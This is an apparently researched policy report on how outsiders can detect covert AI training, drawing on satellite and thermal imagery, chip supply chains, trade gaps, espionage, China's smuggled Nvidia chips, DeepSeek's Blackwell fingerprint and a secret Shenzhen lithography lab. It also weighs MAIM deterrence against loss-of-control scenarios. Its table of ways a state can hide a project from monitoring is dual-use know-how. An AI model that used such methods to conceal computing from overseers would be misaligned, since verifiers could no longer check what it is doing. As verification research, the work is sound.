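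The 10-megawatt figure probably applies to confirming a suspected site, not to finding one in a blind search. The Federation's study warns that even sites above 50 megawatts may look too generic to identify without a prior lead. Building design can also make identification harder. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider satellite surveillance feasible with existing technology but doubt that it can tell AI data centres from others. Both kinds need large halls, power and cooling, and the chips that distinguish them are indoors.

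### Heat

Infrared cameras can show whether a finished building is in use. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is hard to mask. In December 2025 SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a site in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Warm chillers and transformers showed which parts of the site were running.

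The Rockdale site, however, is a Bitcoin mine. An analyst who did not know this could have concluded that a very large computing site was operating, but could not have told whether anyone was training AI there.

SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images often show a data centre starting up days or weeks before the public announcement. That is plausible, but the company has had little chance to demonstrate it. Its first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, and SatVu did not launch another until March 2026. The Rockdale image, which SatVu presented as near-real-time, was therefore probably about two years old when the company released it. Governments also have infrared satellites, but they do not publish how well these monitor data centres.

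### How much Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI's public map of frontier data centers gives some idea of how much a small team can find without secret sources. The map started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By 3 December 2026 the group estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

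Further progress may be slower. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% from 86 sites. Epoch AI's *data centers* now lists 99 sites, but the latest 13 added only about two percentage points. The researchers mostly look for the biggest sites first, and the world's stock of chips keeps growing while they search.

Epoch AI says the map still misses many sites below 100 megawatts and often doesn't identify who uses a data centre. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is only slightly above 100 megawatts. Most of the sites on the map are in the United States, where local governments put many permits online, so the same effort would probably find less in a country that publishes little.

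Epoch AI's estimates are fairly good for the sites it finds. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, its researchers counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. But when they mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. A large intelligence agency should do better, since it can add stolen documents and its own satellites to everything Epoch AI uses.

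### Trade and financial records

Analysts can estimate fairly well how many AI chips exist and who bought them, even before the chips reach any building, because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold. Of the remainder, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

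Those 3.4 million could fill more than 30 clusters of 100,000. Most presumably belong to ordinary businesses, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner, enough for at least one hidden training run near the frontier.

Trade records set an upper limit on the computing power a country could have, and changes in them can give early warning. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for sudden increases in chip imports far beyond what a country's declared data centres need. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, so an agency with current sales figures might learn of a new cluster a few months before the cluster could be used for training. The agency might not learn the cluster's address, and it would learn even less about chips the country made itself.

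Banks can also help, because they already report suspicious payments to the authorities. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which a report by an American bank led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and more than $100 million was seized. Payment records show who paid whom, but not where the equipment went or what it does. A state that pays a domestic supplier through its own banks leaves foreign agencies much less to find.

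Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would restrict, and several modest data centres can act together as one large one. Tracking works best for chips that have not been made yet, since the millions already sold still have to be located.

### Intercepted messages and informants

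An agency that reads the messages of the people building a model might learn how capable it is, which images and invoices do not reveal. It might also learn of a project while it is still a plan, and of test results on the day they come in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that one undisclosed flaw in common workplace software would be enough to spy on most AI companies (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Interception can also supply records that a domestic regulator would request, such as a power company's readings for one site.

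Some countries are more exposed to spying than others. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes security at Western laboratories as "shockingly lax". He thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to penetrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. If so, China can learn more about American projects than the United States can about Chinese ones. American companies could tighten their security, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that this would slow them down.

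Informants can explain what intercepted documents leave unclear. Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible sources, and suggest paying for verified information. They base this idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 three informants in a case against the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

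A foreign agency can pay informants as much as a domestic regulator can, but it can't offer them the same legal protection. An engineer who tells a domestic regulator about a hidden training run may be a protected whistleblower, while one who tells a foreign government may be committing espionage. Nobody can predict whether or when an informant will come forward. Small projects also employ fewer people, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so informants are scarcest at the sites that satellites are most likely to miss.

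### Procurement notices and job advertisements

Published material is often the earliest lead, because organisations must buy equipment and hire staff before opening a data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend looking at suppliers' public statements, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. A job advertisement can reveal a location and an approximate opening date. The skills it lists may also hint at the site's purpose, which satellites can't show.

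Routine official notices can be just as useful. Around 23 September 2026, a local government reported that a second building in Horinger's western zone had passed a completion filing. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers and forecast that the building would open in late December. Leading Chinese companies also release many of their models openly, so foreign agencies can test them directly, though only after training has finished.

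This is also the easiest channel for a government to close, because it can order companies and local officials to publish nothing. The order would have to reach every supplier, recruiter and district office involved, and one careless social media post could expose the project.

### Do rivals see enough to act?

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a theory of deterrence that assumes rivals can watch each other's projects. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country close to building it would alarm its rivals, because that country might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, covertly at first and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should race for dominance. The theory is called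 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

MAIM requires rivals to notice such a project in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an American government programme in the desert as "easily observed by satellite", and estimates that building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual. It is probably right that nobody could hide the building. But a satellite can't show whether the chips inside are producing a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. For that, MAIM relies on espionage and, eventually, on inspections that rivals agree to.

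Arnold argues that governments will make two kinds of mistake. They may raise a false alarm, for example by taking a stockpile of chips as a sign of a secret push towards superintelligence when the owner only plans a national cloud service. They may also miss a real advance that needs little new hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost far less to develop than its American competitors, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. R1 was not hidden, so the surprise suggests that counting chips and buildings can mislead an agency even about work a company publishes.

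An intelligence agency that requires more evidence before flagging a site will raise fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss a real project. Suppose a rival has 100 large data centres, one of which houses a dangerous project, and the agency has a test that flags the dangerous site 90% of the time and each harmless site 10% of the time. The test will flag about ten harmless sites, so any flagged site has only an 8% chance of being the dangerous one. If the agency waits until three independent tests of this kind agree, that chance rises to 88%, but the agency will miss the project 27% of the time instead of 10%. Tests that all depend on power use would do worse, because they would tend to be wrong about the same sites.

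Arnold adds that progress may come too quickly for such a slow approach, and that an agency would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories at once. Spying can also cause the crisis it is meant to prevent, because a government that catches a foreign agent cannot easily tell whether the agent came to monitor its project or to steal it.

Nuclear weapons were easier to detect because testing them released radioactive particles. After the first Soviet test, in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected these particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave a comparable trace, according to an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

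MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on the red line, the act that is supposed to trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors. MIRI objects that companies automate research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross the line, and that rivals would have very little time to act once they did. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. METR had access to a good deal of Anthropic's internal data, much more than a foreign agency would have, and could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

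MIRI also considers the plan circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to accept inspections under the threat of sabotage, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor both far better than they can monitor research, but stopping development at that stage would delay many of AI's benefits.

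Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Governments that cannot see what a rival is doing may strike too early, and clear warnings and agreed steps of escalation should make that less likely. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without specifying a threshold, and no rival has shut down the US power grid to test them. They add that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If it is faster, inspections could help states enforce an earlier red line.

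Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to Arnold is partly convincing, because abandoning MAIM would not give anyone better information. But their answer does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter, since a government that expects to escape notice has little reason to fear it. Moving the red line earlier brings their position closer to MIRI's, but it would still depend on inspections that rivals have not accepted.

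The dispute is mainly about whether a dangerous project has to pass through a stage that outsiders can see, and how long that stage lasts. If superintelligence requires a new gigawatt-scale site, rivals should have about two years to notice the construction, although they would still have to guess the site's purpose. If it only requires an existing data centre to switch from serving customers to automated research, there may be nothing new to photograph and no new chips to trace. An intercepted message or an informant may then be the only way to find out, so the earlier example's 24% chance of detection over a three-month run is probably an overestimate for a converted site.

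## What have outsiders learned about China's undisclosed AI computing?

China is the best available test of what outsiders can learn about hidden AI computing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so American officials, research groups and journalists have reasons to look for chips that got there anyway. They have roughly estimated the total number of these chips and documented a few cases in detail, but they can seldom connect the cases to the totals.

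Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful total. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about as much computing power as xAI had at the time, and roughly a third of China's total.

### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts from reports of diverted chips. Researchers listed the allegations they could find in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. Almost 90% of the total comes from two cases, one involving employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

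The researchers then reduced the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and divided the result by the share of smuggling they thought had become public. In a simplified version of the calculation, three quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others add up to about 191,000. If the reports are 80% accurate, about 153,000 remain. If a quarter of all smuggling has become public, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the assumptions at once, gives a median of 530,000.

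Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last step. In the simplified version, a detection rate of 80% gives a total of 190,000, while a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI's own range for this method is nearly the same, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so the researchers drew on estimates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%).

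The second estimate starts from the Chinese black market, where dealers can advertise because selling the chips is legal in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers mentioned implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

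The two estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. For example, Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in mid-2025 came from the alleged Super Micro scheme. Averaging the two results also makes the final range narrower than either range alone, so the real uncertainty may be more than fivefold. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but this offers limited confirmation because both that estimate and Epoch AI's model of the black market build on CNAS's work.

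These figures are enough to establish that smuggling was substantial. Even the low estimate is enough chips to fill almost three of the 100,000-chip clusters in the earlier example, and the high estimate is enough to fill 16. But a government relying on these figures could not determine whether smuggled chips made up a fifth of China's AI computing power or more than half, or who had them.

### Customs records

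Trade statistics provide a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers with as much computing power per dollar as those in the Super Micro case, they would provide about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

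Gaps between two countries' trade records can also have innocent causes. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in Chinese statistics. The trade also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

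One clue is the price of servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, and believe that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1,000 watts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.5 million H100s, close to the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is based partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and that outsiders can't check.

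### China's official total

On 21 April 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, said that China's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflops is a billion billion operations a second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reported that this official figure was more than 6,000 times China's total in the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers, and suggested that the difference might be a "dark pool" of computing.

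Most of that gap has causes other than secrecy. CGTN (2026) reported that the official total counts operations on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most AI work. The Top500 tests computers on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need and which take much more computation. Experts estimate that China's machines would reach about 120 to 230 exaflops on a Top500-style measure, according to Particle News, so the difference in precision explains a factor of about 8 to 16. The remaining factor of roughly 400 to 700 comes from machines missing from the ranking, including ordinary cloud data centres and supercomputers whose owners have stopped submitting results.

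An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so 1,882 exaflops is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by making them or importing them legally. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total close to the official one:

| Estimate | Date | Published figure | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | August 2025 | 780 exaflops | 0.8 |
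| Chinese government | End of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, legal and smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Derived from its smuggling report | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Chinese government | End of March 2026 | 1,882 exaflops | 1.9 |
| Chinese government | July 2026 | 2,450 exaflops | 2.5 |

The other official figures come from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*. They should be read with some caution, because a change in what officials counted probably explains part of the increase between August and December 2025. The total rose in that period by the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. It is also unclear whether owners of smuggled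 chips report them to the government.

A national total also doesn't show how much training a country can do. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but delivers eight to ten times as much frontier training. Chips from different Chinese makers are also hard to combine in one training run. But an estimate based only on AI chips can miss large computers such as LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that has been in development since 2023 and uses only general-purpose processors (Dongarra, 2026).

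### Super Micro and Megaspeed

American prosecutors allege that Super Micro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically alleges the arrival of only $510 million of those servers, in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the intermediary could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that most of its servers went to China through brokers. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

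As the case shows, a government watching a foreign rival's project sometimes has jurisdiction over part of it. American officials can question an American supplier and obtain its records. Encrypted messages have also revealed how smugglers moved Nvidia chips to China and Russia (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Officials may know much more than they publish. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the allegations public, and researchers outside government could not have included the case in their totals until then.

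The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia did not look, so Epoch AI allowed for anything from none to all of them having reached China. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 15 national security and AI specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips.

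### University orders and defence tenders

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit in Washington that investigates illicit trade, looked for smaller purchases in public records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Both totals are tiny compared with the alleged Super Micro scheme, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

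These records do name buyers and suppliers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists four Nvidia A100s that an institute under China's industry ministry bought for a communications management platform. The supplier was part of a state-linked technology group and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defence company, invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely. Yang (2026) later reported similar purchases in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

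Links of this kind do not prove military use. A university that works with a defence company also has students, hospitals and civilian research, and the purpose stated in a tender may be the real one. A tender also shows only what a buyer wants, and the maritime university had not yet awarded its contract when C4ADS examined it. Four A100s amount to about 1.3 H100-equivalents, so purchases like these offer some evidence of how restricted chips enter China but very little about whether its armed forces are training large models.

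### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

The most complete public case outsiders have assembled is against DeepSeek. The company disclosed that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. A year later the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to develop its next model. The chips had entered China through countries that were allowed to buy them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

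On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) says the official expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the "expansive use of export controls" but neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

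The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that the official also predicted DeepSeek would say it had used Huawei chips. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, it said only that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. The stage matters because pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, needs much more computing power than most later stages.

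In July a transcript of a private investor meeting leaked. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 Blackwells. DeepSeek paused its fundraising after the comments spread online, according to Fan and Li (2026). Cunningham concluded that the Huawei chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later training, but found no evidence that DeepSeek had used them to pre-train V4.

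Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided technical evidence on 12 November. Before training starts, software sets a model's weights to random-looking numbers. These numbers depend partly on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores, and training does not erase all traces of them. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the researchers could search for the chip that would have produced the original numbers.

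Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell chips, while V3 matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American chips, it did not remove these. The researchers also tested 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the method's results agreed with every disclosure. Given the number of combinations they tried, the best match expected by chance would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The best match for each of six Chinese models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so coincidence is very unlikely.

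The fingerprint shows only which chip the developer used to create the model's starting numbers, so the developer could in principle have moved the training to other chips. This is hard to rule out from computing power alone. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro, the larger version, needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000. By Cunningham's training ratio, 16,000 Ascends would do the work of about 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s, which is within that range. But a developer with enough Blackwells would have little reason to start a model on them and then pre-train it on slower chips.

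The fingerprint also does not show where the chips were. Chinese companies have often rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed, with restrictions on users and purposes. The public evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells is now strong, but the evidence that someone broke export law to supply them is much weaker, because only the official and the unnamed sources place the chips in China.

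On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to restrict renting, announcing rules to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips abroad (Wright 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*). CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two of Nvidia's customers in California were Chinese-owned, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out all such computing.

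The American government said it knew about the chips two months before V4's release, but outsiders had no evidence they could check until almost seven months after the release. Satellites would have been little help, because a cluster of 2,500 Blackwells draws only about 2.5 to 3.5 megawatts before cooling, well below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable. The cluster's computing power is less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total, so it would not stand out in trade data either.

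### A company evading export law

DeepSeek had to hide its suppliers from the United States, but it had no obvious need to hide them from China, where selling the chips is legal. It also wanted people to use its model, so it announced V4, described how it worked and published the weights, which gave researchers the evidence they needed. This doesn't show that the Chinese state organised the purchases, although a government that tolerates a black market makes smuggling easier.

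The discoveries about DeepSeek and the smugglers probably overstate what outsiders would learn about a programme that Beijing wanted to hide. Beijing could keep the weights secret, buy without public tenders and use Chinese-made chips, which would leave no American supplier to prosecute. A closer parallel to such a programme is China's secret project in Shenzhen to build advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

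Even a state would still find larger data centres harder to conceal. Although Huawei's Horinger data centre uses Chinese chips, Epoch AI estimated that it had reached 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts by August 2026. V4-Pro's training cluster would have needed about 7% of that computing power, and nobody has publicly identified the building that housed it.

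## What does a state add when it does the hiding?

DeepSeek's suppliers had to avoid American officials, but inside China they could sell openly. If Beijing itself wanted to hide an AI programme, the customs service, the statistics office and the police could all help. This is called state sponsorship, in which a government uses its money, laws, land or security services to keep a project secret. The domestic regulator then stops monitoring the project and may help hide it. Foreign intelligence services lose the sources that the government controls but keep the rest.

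A government can do at least eight things for a secret project that a company cannot do, or can do only weakly:

| What the government does | Channels it weakens | Channels it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies the work | Published research, job advertisements, casual talk by staff | Foreign satellites |
| Punishes leakers | Whistleblowers and informants at home | Defectors who are already abroad |
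| Exempts the site from permits | Building, air and water files; lawsuits by residents | The building and its heat, seen from above |
| Adjusts published statistics | National totals for electricity, imports and computing | The figures that trading partners publish |
| Uses military land as cover | Neighbours, journalists, drones | Foreign satellites |
| Pays from a secret budget | Company accounts, reports by domestic banks | Foreign sellers' invoices and foreign banks |
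| Runs counter-intelligence | Recruited agents, intercepted messages | Satellites and foreign suppliers' records |
| Puts pressure on suppliers | Notices and records of domestic firms | Foreign firms with little business in the country |

Governments seldom publish how they protect secret projects, so most of these effects are inferences from how each channel works.

The biggest change is probably that a state can imprison people who talk, if it has classified the work. A company can dismiss an engineer or sue for breach of contract, and laws such as California's SB 53 limit even that. The threat of prison is much weaker once the engineer is abroad, so a government with a secret has good reason to control its experts' travel.

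*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes threats to deter people from joining covert AI projects. World leaders would publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and investigators would run sting operations to catch researchers and chip owners willing to take part. Stings would help against a company or a rogue agency, but a government that sponsors the project is unlikely to run them against its own staff. An earlier public declaration might still give a reluctant engineer grounds to refuse.

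Permit exemptions would remove the kind of evidence that exposed xAI's turbines, because residents would have no official number to compare with their own count. False statistics are harder to sustain. Xiao Yi's officials could hide a mining company's electricity use because Fuzhou compiled the figures itself, and a national government could likewise falsify totals that foreigners read. But if it understated its server imports, its figures would not match the exporting country's records, which it cannot alter.

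Secret budgets have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart expect that covert AI projects might leave a substantial money trail because they are so expensive, and suggest that agencies look for purchases of raw materials, chips and other data-centre components. The buyer's government can hide its own payments but has no control over a foreign seller's records, so a state that can make the equipment at home leaves the shortest trail.

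### The formula with three channels missing

The detection example in the opening section had five independent channels, each with a 20% chance per year of revealing a project. Suppose these are the five that Wasil and colleagues list, and that state sponsorship removes energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Remote sensing and whistleblowers remain, so the watcher's chance of detecting the project is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, within a year and 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, within three years.

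| Time during which the project gives off signs | Chance of noticing with five channels | Chance of noticing with two channels |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 24% | 11% |
| One year | 67% | 36% |
| Two years | 89% | 59% |
| Three years | 96% | 74% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities. In this example, sponsorship mostly delays detection. The watcher has a 90% chance of noticing within about 2.1 years with five channels, and within about 5.2 years with two. That delay may be long enough for a short project to finish. With two channels, a three-month training run in an existing data centre would escape notice almost nine times in ten.

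Complete removal is an extreme assumption. If sponsorship only reduced the three channels from 20% to 5% each, the chance of noticing would be 45% in the first year and 83% over three years. A few carelessly written invoices or one accurate meter reading would therefore help a foreign agency a good deal.

After noticing a hidden project, a foreign government must still prove the case and act in time. With the earlier 50% chance for each of these steps, the chance that concealment fails within a year drops from 17% to 9%. Proof is probably also harder to get when a state does the hiding, because a government can refuse to answer questions and no foreign court can order it to open a laboratory.

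### The laboratory in Shenzhen

The most detailed recent account of such a project in China is about a chipmaking machine rather than a training run. ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In December, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025.

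The prototype came out of a six-year government effort to make China self-sufficient in chips. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December it had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Analysts had expected China to need about a decade to catch up.

The team included former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. One of them received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. According to Reuters' sources, nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the engineers were building, or even that they were there.

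Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. It kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Staff on the chip teams often slept on site during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones.

A private company could copy some of these precautions, such as isolating its teams, but it could not issue false identity cards or offer much protection from foreign courts. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support. Two people familiar with China's recruitment told Reuters that some recruits with foreign citizenship had received Chinese passports and kept their other nationality, although Chinese law prohibits dual nationality.

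Despite the false names, guards and threat of prosecution, at least three people described the project to Reuters within a year of the prototype's completion, so human sources could clearly still reveal it. But the project had reached its first big technical goal before the public heard of it.

Some of the activity around the laboratory was public. Government policy documents listed signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for chip experts who came from abroad. A team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun that worked on the prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. From this evidence, an analyst could have guessed that China was working hard on EUV, but not that a machine already existed.

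Foreign parts were another weak point. The builders salvaged components from older ASML machines and, according to two of the sources, used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports. China's less advanced machines also depend on foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports the Financial Times' finding that the leading Chinese machine for the older deep-ultraviolet method uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. Because Zeiss has only one customer for these lenses, it should be able to work out where the ones in the Chinese machine came from.

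Ordinary company records can also reveal connections. Yuliangsheng, which made that machine, shares a Shanghai address with another company, Aishengna, according to corporate and recruitment records cited in a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

A hidden training run would leave a different mix of evidence from the Shenzhen lithography project. A large AI cluster needs power and cooling equipment that is conspicuous from above, whereas one factory floor looks like any other. A training run can also be over in three months, while the lithography project involved thousands of people over several years. The Shenzhen case is therefore better evidence of how well a state can control people than of how well it can hide from satellites.

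If the project succeeds, it will also make later AI programmes easier to hide. One source said China wanted to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines. Foreign agencies would then have far fewer invoices, customs forms and cooperative suppliers to consult.

### What foreign services may have known earlier

Hints had appeared online nine months before Reuters' report. On 7 and 8 March 2025, two users of the social network X posted the same photograph, supposedly of an interferometer, an instrument that measures position very precisely, from a Huawei EUV machine. According to All About Industries, one of the users wrote that Huawei was testing the machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, and planned mass production for 2026.

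Clarke pointed out in *China-developed EUV lithography could trial in 2025* that the posts gave no source, and called the timetable uncertain. It proved far too optimistic. Asia Times notes Chinese media reports that two teams were developing EUV light sources in parallel, so the photograph may not have come from the Shenzhen project. The posts would have given an agency a reason to look at Huawei's sites in the area, but very little reliable information.

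Dutch intelligence was aware of part of the pattern, warning in an April 2025 report that China was using espionage to obtain advanced technology and was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. But knowing that lithography engineers were being hired would not have revealed what they had built. That month, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. He may have meant commercial machines, which China still does not have.

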